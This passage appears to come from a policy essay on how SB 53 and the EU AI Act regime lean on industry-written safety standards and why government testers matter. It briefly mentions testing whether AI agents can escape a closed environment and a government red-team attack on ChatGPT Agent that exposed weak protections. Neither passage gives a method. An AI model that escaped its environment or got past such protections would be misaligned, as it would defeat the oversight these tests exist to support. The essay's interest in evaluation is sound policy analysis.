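Legislators rarely write technical tests into a statute, because the tests would soon be out of date. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum already publishes advice that could count as best practice, and SAFA may soon do the same. The companies writing this advice would therefore influence how a binding law works, without any legislature having approved their text.

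This arrangement is useful when the standards are good. If the Forum found a better way to test whether agents can escape a closed environment, developers could adopt it without waiting for California to amend SB 53. The state could then sue a company that wrote the method into its framework but didn't use it. This would give the Forum a form of enforcement it lacks and the state technical detail it would struggle to produce.

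But if every developer agrees that a brief test is enough, a regulator will struggle to prove that a careful company would have done more. The law would then mostly require developers to keep doing what they had already chosen to do.

The EU has a stronger check on this. Its Code of Practice is a temporary guide until European standards organisations write formal standards. Company engineers help write these, but the Commission has to accept a standard before developers can rely on it to show they comply with the AI Act. A company can then choose another method, but it must persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough.

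Government testers can help officials decide whether to accept an industry's standard. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, was direct evidence that OpenAI's existing protections were inadequate, which officials could not have learned from a document about best practice. Australia wants its Safety Institute to advise the new regulator as global standards change. The institute could do this better if it were able to test frontier models itself, because the companies it was checking may have written many of those standards.
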